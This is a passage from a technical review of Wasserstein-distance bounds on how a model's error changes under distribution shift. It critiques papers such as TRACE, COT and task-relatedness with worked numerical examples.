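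The rate follows from how little space a sample covers. Suppose the data fill a d-dimensional cube with side 1 evenly, and let V be the volume of a ball with radius 1. Balls of radius t around the n sample points cover at most a share n · V · t^d of the cube, and all the mass outside them has to travel farther than t to reach a sample point. Averaging over t gives

W_1(μ, μ_n) ≥ (d/(d + 1)) · (nV)^(−1/d).

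With d = 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, and n = 50,000 points, the right side is 6.7. With 2.5 billion points it is still 6.6. Two random points in this cube are only about 11.4 apart.

Real images occupy only a small part of the cube. Weed and Bach (2017), in *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, prove rates for general distributions, including ones concentrated in this way. If the data lie on a smooth k-dimensional surface, the estimation error shrinks as n^(−1/k), however many pixels there are. This is a large improvement if k is 3 or 4, but with k = 20, halving the error still takes about a million times as much data.

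Weed and Bach also show that the rate can change as n grows. For example, suppose the data form ten equally common clusters that are 10 apart, and each cluster fills a 784-dimensional cube with side 0.01. In a small sample, most of the error comes from having the wrong share of points in each cluster, which contributes about 12/√n, or 1.2 for 100 points and 0.12 for 10,000. The error within clusters stays above 0.06 for any realistic n, so more data hardly helps beyond a few tens of thousands of points.

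For an upper bound, the sampling error at least goes in a harmless direction. Suppose the data fit in a region of diameter D.

1. By duality, some 1-Lipschitz function g has averages under μ and ν that differ by exactly W_1(μ, ν).
2. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far a sample average strays from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the sample averages of g differ by at least W_1(μ, ν) − D√(ln(1/δ)/n).
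3. The distance W_1(μ_n, ν_n) is the largest such difference over all 1-Lipschitz functions, so it is at least as large as the difference for g.

With probability at least 1 − δ, W_1(μ, ν) ≤ W_1(μ_n, ν_n) + D√(ln(1/δ)/n), where the correction shrinks as 1/√n in any dimension. For images with 784 pixels between 0 and 1, D is 28, so with 50,000 images and 95% confidence the correction is 0.22. The sample distance is therefore rarely much too small, but in high dimensions it is usually much too large. For example, two samples of 50,000 points drawn uniformly from the cube of all such images are at least 6.7 apart on average, although the true distance is 0.

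### Faster substitutes

The time to solve the transport problem exactly grows roughly as n³. The Sinkhorn method adds an entropy term with weight η to the transport cost, like the one in Chen and Xia's measure of covariate shift, and graphics processors can then solve the problem quickly. The entropy term spreads the plan out, so even two identical domains have a positive cost C_η. The debiased Sinkhorn divergence subtracts this part:

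C_η(μ, ν) − ½C_η(μ, μ) − ½C_η(ν, ν).

The subtraction also removes much of the sampling noise, but the result can fall below the true distance. Let μ have half its mass at −1 and half at 1, and let ν have all its mass at 0, so that W_1 = 1. With squared distance as the cost and a very large η, the three terms are 1, −1 and 0, so the divergence is 0. A smaller η reduces this error but slows the computation.

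The sliced Wasserstein distance projects both samples onto random lines, computes W_1 on each line by sorting the points, and averages the results. Because each projection is one-dimensional, the sampling error for bounded data shrinks as 1/√n in any number of dimensions. But projection never increases the distance between points, so the sliced distance is never larger than W_1 and can be much smaller. If every point moves by the same vector v in d dimensions, W_1 is ‖v‖ but the sliced distance is about 0.8‖v‖/√d, which is about 0.8 for a shift of length 28 in 784 dimensions. Multiplying the sliced distance by L_x therefore doesn't give an upper bound on the change in error.

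One can also measure distances between feature vectors. If the features come from the predictor's own layers, the bound holds with the slope of the remaining layers, as in Chen and Xia. Another network may give the same features to inputs that the predictor treats differently. For example, if its features ignore colour, the distance between red and green digits is 0 even if the predictor relies on colour.

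### The slope of a trained network

The earlier upper bound on a network's Lipschitz constant is the product of its layers' norms. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) derives this bound for networks of linear or convolutional layers with activation functions of Lipschitz constant 1, such as ReLU. The product can be far too large because consecutive layers may stretch different directions most. Suppose one layer multiplies its two inputs by 10 and 0.1, and the next multiplies them by 0.1 and 10. Each layer has norm 10, so the product is 100, but together the two layers leave every vector unchanged. Twenty such pairs give a product of 10^40 for a network whose true constant is 1.

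Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, found a gap of about this size in ResNet50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They compared the product with the largest gradient norm over a sample of inputs. A gradient norm is the slope at a point in the steepest direction, so the largest one in a sample is a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The product was about 40 orders of magnitude larger than this lower bound.

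| Estimate | Compared with the true constant | Practical for |
|---|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | never smaller | networks without ordinary attention layers |
| Tighter certified estimates | never smaller | small datasets, at most about CIFAR-10 |
| Largest gradient norm on data | never larger | large networks, at a high cost |
| 99% quantile of gradient norms on data | never larger, usually smaller | large networks, at a high cost |

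Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large networks. Even the lower bound is slow to compute. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing it on all 1.2 million ImageNet training images takes almost as long as training the network.

They argue that the gradient estimate is much closer to the true value than the product of norms is. For a small classifier with two inputs, the largest gradient norm was 135.8 at the 45 training points and 144.2 on a grid of a million points, while the product of norms was 389.1. For ResNet18 on ImageNet, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes, and the slopes at these new points were less than twice as large. The estimate grows with the sample size. It averaged 220 on 50,000 random images and 262 on 400,000, and it is about 279 on the full training set.

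These are slopes of the networks' outputs rather than of the loss. For cross-entropy, multiplying the slope of the logits by √2 gives an upper limit on the slope of the loss, but the loss can be much flatter where the model is confident.

The loss can also be steep between the two domains even when its gradients at the data points are small. Suppose the loss is 1/(1 + e^(−100x)), with all of μ at −1 and all of ν at 1. The loss rises from almost 0 to almost 1, but its slope at both points is about 10^(−42), so multiplying the largest gradient on the data by the distance of 2 gives practically 0. The true Lipschitz constant is 25, reached at x = 0, where there are no data. The earlier bound for smooth losses accounts for this with a curvature term, but that term requires its own worst-case constant.

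### Adding 1 to every pixel

In the Color Shifted MNIST experiment of Schapiro and Zhao, the Wasserstein distance is exactly 28, so it doesn't need to be estimated. For a loss between 0 and 1, the bound is informative only if L_x is below 1/28 ≈ 0.036. In Khromov and Singh's tests, lower bounds on the output slopes of six convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 ranged from 106 to 756. If a digit classifier's loss had an L_x of 106, the bound would be about 3,000.

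A flatter network wouldn't help, because a good classifier can't have such a small constant. Suppose a model has loss 0 for the right label and 1 for any wrong label, and the source data include images of a 3 and a 7. With the label fixed at "3", the loss is 0 at the first image and 1 at the second, so L_x is at least 1 divided by the distance between them. Images with pixels between 0 and 1 are at most 28 apart, so L_x is at least 1/28 and the bound is at least 1. Typical MNIST images are at most about 13 apart, which raises the bound to more than 2. The bound is this large because the shift moves every image farther than the distance to an image of another digit.

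The plain network that Schapiro and Zhao trained with Adam still classified 85% of the shifted images correctly, so its 0–1 error rose by at most 0.15. The shift brightens the whole image and leaves the contrast between the digit and its background unchanged. W_1 and L_x don't measure whether the data move in a direction that affects the model's predictions.

### TRACE

Anjidani, Tehrani and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to make a bound of this kind fully computable. In their main example, a hospital updates an imaging model with data from another hospital's scanners. They ask how much the error on the *old* patients changes, which is |E_μ(θ_ν) − E_μ(θ_μ)|, where θ_μ is the old model and θ_ν the new one. They assume a pure covariate shift and use the triangle inequality to split the change into parts:

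- **Generalization gaps.** These are the differences between each model's training loss and its error on its own domain.
- **Empirical shift.** The old model's average loss differs between the old and new samples by at most L_x(θ_μ) · W_1(μ_n, ν_n), plus a term for label noise.
- **Model change.** On the new sample, the two models' average losses differ by at most √2 times the average distance between their logits.
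- **Population shift.** The new model's error differs between the two domains by at most L_x(θ_ν) · W_1, where W_1 is the distance between the input distributions.

The two shift steps have a gap because Anjidani and colleagues define L_x as the largest slope of the loss in the input with the label fixed, but under covariate shift the label can change along with the input. Suppose a label is positive exactly when x is above 0, μ has all its mass at −0.5, and ν has all its mass at 0.5. A model that always gives "negative" a probability of 0.9 has L_x = 0, so the population shift term is 0, but its cross-entropy rises from 0.1 under μ to 2.3 under ν.

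The final inequality is still true, and a shorter proof gives a stronger version. Let h(x) be the largest difference, over all labels, between the two models' losses at x.

1. Both errors are on μ, so they differ by at most the average of h over inputs from μ.
2. The function h changes by at most L_x(θ_μ) + L_x(θ_ν) per unit of distance. Its average over μ is therefore at most its average over ν plus (L_x(θ_μ) + L_x(θ_ν)) · W_1.
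3. For cross-entropy, h(x) is at most √2 times the distance between the two models' logits.

This gives the model change and the two shift terms without the generalization gaps, the label noise or the assumption of covariate shift. Both errors concern the old patients, so only the model changes between them. The distance between the domains enters through the shift terms because the method compares the models' outputs on new inputs instead of old ones. But estimating W_1 already requires inputs from the old domain, and with those one can average the disagreement over μ directly and drop the shift terms. With labelled examples from the old domain that neither model trained on, one can measure both errors directly. Anjidani and colleagues agree that measuring the change is straightforward, and present TRACE as a way to explain it.

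### Which guarantees do the estimates lose?

To compute the bound, Anjidani and colleagues replace each L_x with the 99% quantile of the loss's gradient norms on held-out data. They replace W_1 with a debiased Sinkhorn divergence between image features from a fixed ResNet-50, scaled to length 1. Their corollary holds with high probability if the gradient quantiles are at least as large as the true Lipschitz constants. That condition holds for a linear function, whose slope is the same everywhere, but rarely for a neural network. The inequality they cite for the quantile's sampling error limits the error in rank, not in value. With 1,000 examples and 95% confidence, the estimate could lie anywhere from the 95% quantile to the maximum, and even an exact 99% quantile is not a Lipschitz constant.

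The distance loses its guarantee in several ways:

- The Sinkhorn divergence uses squared distances, so its value is closer to W_2² than to W_1. If every feature vector moves by 0.1 in the same direction, it gives about 0.01, a tenth of W_1.
- The gradients are taken with respect to the input, but the distance is between features. A conversion factor is supposed to correct for this, and its default value is 1.
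- The remainder for sampling error shrinks as n^(−1/d) and contains unknown constants. With 2,048 features, a million samples reduce the factor n^(−1/d) only from 1 to 0.993. The one-sided argument above would avoid this term for an exact sample distance.

The assumed range of the loss is also too small. Anjidani and colleagues clip logits to between −10 and 10 and give 10 + ln C as the largest cross-entropy for C classes. If the true class has a logit of −10 and another class has a logit of 10, the loss is at least 20.

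The paper's totals for synthetic data also omit the remainders and include only the gaps, the model change and the empirical shift. For two classes, 1,000 samples and 95% confidence, the label noise term alone would add about 1.0.

### How TRACE performed

In the synthetic tasks, a model must separate two clusters of points ("blobs") or two interlocking crescents ("moons"), and the data shift by increasing amounts. The rows below use 2,000 samples.

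| Task and shift | True change in loss | TRACE total | Model change | Empirical shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blobs, 0.25 | 0.047 | 2.09 | 2.06 | 0.0003 |
| Blobs, 1.0 | 0.710 | 32.72 | 32.68 | 0.005 |
| Moons, 0.25 | 0.012 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Moons, 1.0 | 0.049 | 6.41 | 3.03 | 3.36 |
| Moons, 2.0 | 0.330 | 21.54 | 12.02 | 9.50 |

The totals are between 45 and 131 times the true change, but they grow with it. To rank cases, Anjidani and colleagues use a score that rescales the shift part to the same typical size as the model change. The score's Spearman correlation with the true change, which compares only the order of the cases, was 0.98 for blobs and 0.82 for moons. In the blobs task, the empirical shift is nearly 0 even though the data moved, probably because a confident model has almost no slope at its own data points.

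The paper also uses an idealized ridge regression calculation as evidence that the bound grows at the right rate. The inputs shift by a vector v, and the paper concludes that both the true change in error and the bound are proportional to ‖v‖. But its own formulas make the changes in the weights and the error proportional to ‖v‖². With one input, a true weight of 1 and a ridge penalty of 1, retraining after a shift of 0.1 lowers the error on the old domain by 0.0025, and retraining after a shift of 0.01 lowers it by 0.000025. The ratio of a bound linear in ‖v‖ to the true change therefore grows without limit as the shift shrinks.

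The first image experiment adapts a photograph classifier to paintings, adding 50 labelled paintings in each round. One policy picks the batch closest to the photographs in Wasserstein distance, and the other uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). The table gives the ranking score and the absolute change in error on photographs, in percentage points.

| Labelled paintings | Wasserstein: score | Wasserstein: change | MMD: score | MMD: change |
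|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 42.7 | 5.8 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| 100 | 49.1 | 8.7 | 51.1 | 3.7 |
| 150 | 47.2 | 6.8 | 65.9 | 2.2 |
| 200 | 45.6 | 5.7 | 65.5 | 4.4 |
| 250 | 44.8 | 5.1 | 79.9 | 4.5 |

Anjidani and colleagues read this as a success, because the MMD policy's score rises sharply and exposes an unstable model. But the MMD policy changed the error on photographs less in every round, and its score was higher from the second round on. Over all ten rows, the rank correlation between the score and the change in error is −0.26. They also report that the bound is a stable 5 to 9 times the true change, but they get this ratio by dividing the ranking score by a change in error measured in percentage points. The first ratio, 42.7/5.8, would be over 700 if the error were expressed as a fraction. For the MMD policy, the ratios run from 12 to 30.

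The second image experiment tests a gate that approves or rejects an updated model. Twenty candidates, trained further on sketches, are considered as replacements for a model trained on photographs. A candidate counts as harmful if its loss on photographs rises by more than 0.13. The gate score had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the rise in loss and ranked all 11 harmful candidates above the 9 harmless ones. A simple baseline, the model's average confidence in its top answer, misordered two of the 99 pairs of harmful and harmless candidates. At thresholds of 0.10 and 0.23, the two methods ordered pairs equally well.

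This is good evidence for comparing models' outputs, but it doesn't test the Wasserstein term, because the estimated Wasserstein distance was nearly the same for all 20 candidates. The score therefore amounted to the average distance between the old and new models' logits.

### Can a loose bound still rank shifts or models?

A bound that is 50 times too large can still rank cases correctly if it is about 50 times too large in every case. That is plausible when one fixed model is tested on increasingly strong versions of the same shift, as with the blobs. The ranking fails across different kinds of shift. Rotating a digit by 60 degrees moves its ink but hardly changes the total amount, so pairing each image with its rotated copy gives a distance of at most about 13, less than half the distance for Color Shifted MNIST. Yet Schapiro and Zhao's Adam model did much worse on the rotated digits,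 getting 25% of them right, compared with 85% of the brightened digits in Color Shifted MNIST.

Ranking different models on one shift depends instead on L_x, the slope of the loss with respect to the input. In the tests by Nakai and colleagues described earlier, ranking models by L_x gave the correct order for about 58% of model pairs, judged by how much accuracy each model lost on corrupted images.

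### Transporting predictions instead of inputs

Lu, Qin and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport*, predict a classifier's error on unlabelled target data without a Lipschitz constant. Their method, Confidence Optimal Transport (COT), works on the model's outputs:

1. Run the model on n target inputs and record its class probabilities for each.
2. Draw n labels from the source data.
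3. Pair each set of probabilities with one label so that the average cost is as small as possible. The cost of a pair is 1 minus the probability that the model gives to that label.
4. Report the average cost as the predicted error.

If each input could take its most likely label, COT's error estimate would be 1 minus the model's average confidence, a common estimate that is often too optimistic. But COT also requires the labels to occur in the same proportions as in the source. Suppose two classes are equally common in both source and target, and the model gives class A a probability of 0.95 on every target input. Average confidence predicts an error of 5%. COT must pair half the inputs with class B, at a distance of 0.95 each, and the other half with class A, at a distance of 0.05 each, so it predicts 50%, which is the true error.

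A variant, COTT, sets a cost threshold so that the share of source examples above it equals the source error, then uses the share of target inputs above it as the predicted target error. Lu and colleagues tested both methods on eleven datasets. The table shows the average gap between predicted and true error, in percentage points, for both methods and for an earlier one that sets a threshold on confidence (measured by entropy).

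| Data | Average confidence | Confidence threshold | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with corruptions | 9.1 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| ImageNet with corruptions | 10.3 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 1.4 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Nonliving-26, unseen subtypes of each class | 31.4 | 16.6 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Camelyon17, tissue images | 9.4 | 7.7 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| CivilComments, online comments | 1.5 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

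These gaps are small enough to be useful, unlike those of the error-difference bound on images. But COT estimates the true error without giving an upper bound on it. Lu and colleagues prove that the estimate is never below the average-confidence estimate. The method also assumes that the label proportions stay the same, which is false for CivilComments, where COTT predicted too high an error. If the model confidently swaps two equally common classes, the predicted labels still have the right proportions, so COT predicts an error of 0% when the true error is 100%.

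### Choosing a pre-trained model

Mehra, Zhang and Hamm (2023), in *Understanding the Transferability of Representations via Task-Relatedness*, use a Wasserstein bound to judge how well a pre-trained network's features will suit a new task. They start from a reference task, such as ImageNet, and transform it to resemble the target by reweighting its classes, mapping its labels to the target's labels and applying a linear map to its features. The target classifier's loss is at most the sum of three terms: the reweighted loss on the reference task, a term for ambiguity in the label map, and τ · W_1 between the transformed features and the target's features. The constant τ limits how fast the loss can change with the features, and a penalty during training encourages the classifier to stay within that limit. W_1 is computed by matching only points with the same label. They call the sum task-relatedness,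 and a lower value means the tasks are more closely related.

The paper describes the bound as tight. With features from the image model CLIP and the digit dataset MNIST as the reference, the bound for USPS, another digit dataset, was 2.46 and the actual loss was 2.02. But a classifier that gives each of the ten digits a probability of 1/10 always has a cross-entropy of ln 10 ≈ 2.30. We therefore already know that the best classifier's loss is at most 2.30, so the bound of 2.46 adds no information.

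Mehra and colleagues also tested whether the measure can pick a pre-trained model. For five models and three image datasets, they compared it with accuracy after training the whole network on the target. To save time, they replaced the Wasserstein distance with the differences between the means and covariances of the two feature distributions. A useful score should correlate strongly and negatively with accuracy, since a low value means the tasks are closely related.

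| Target dataset | Task-relatedness | Task-relatedness without target labels | LEEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | −0.77 | −0.76 | 0.80 |
| Textures | −0.97 | −0.91 | 0.96 |
| Aircraft | −0.72 | −0.16 | 0.92 |

LEEP is an earlier score that compares the pre-trained model's predictions with the target labels and uses no transport distance. Higher LEEP values are better, and the score did about as well as task-relatedness on two datasets and better on the third. With only five models, a correlation must exceed about 0.88 in absolute value to be significant at the usual 5% level, and for task-relatedness only the result on textures does. When target labels are unavailable, the method uses the transformed reference classifier to label the target data, which Mehra and colleagues say works when that classifier is accurate on the target. On aircraft, the correlation nearly vanished.
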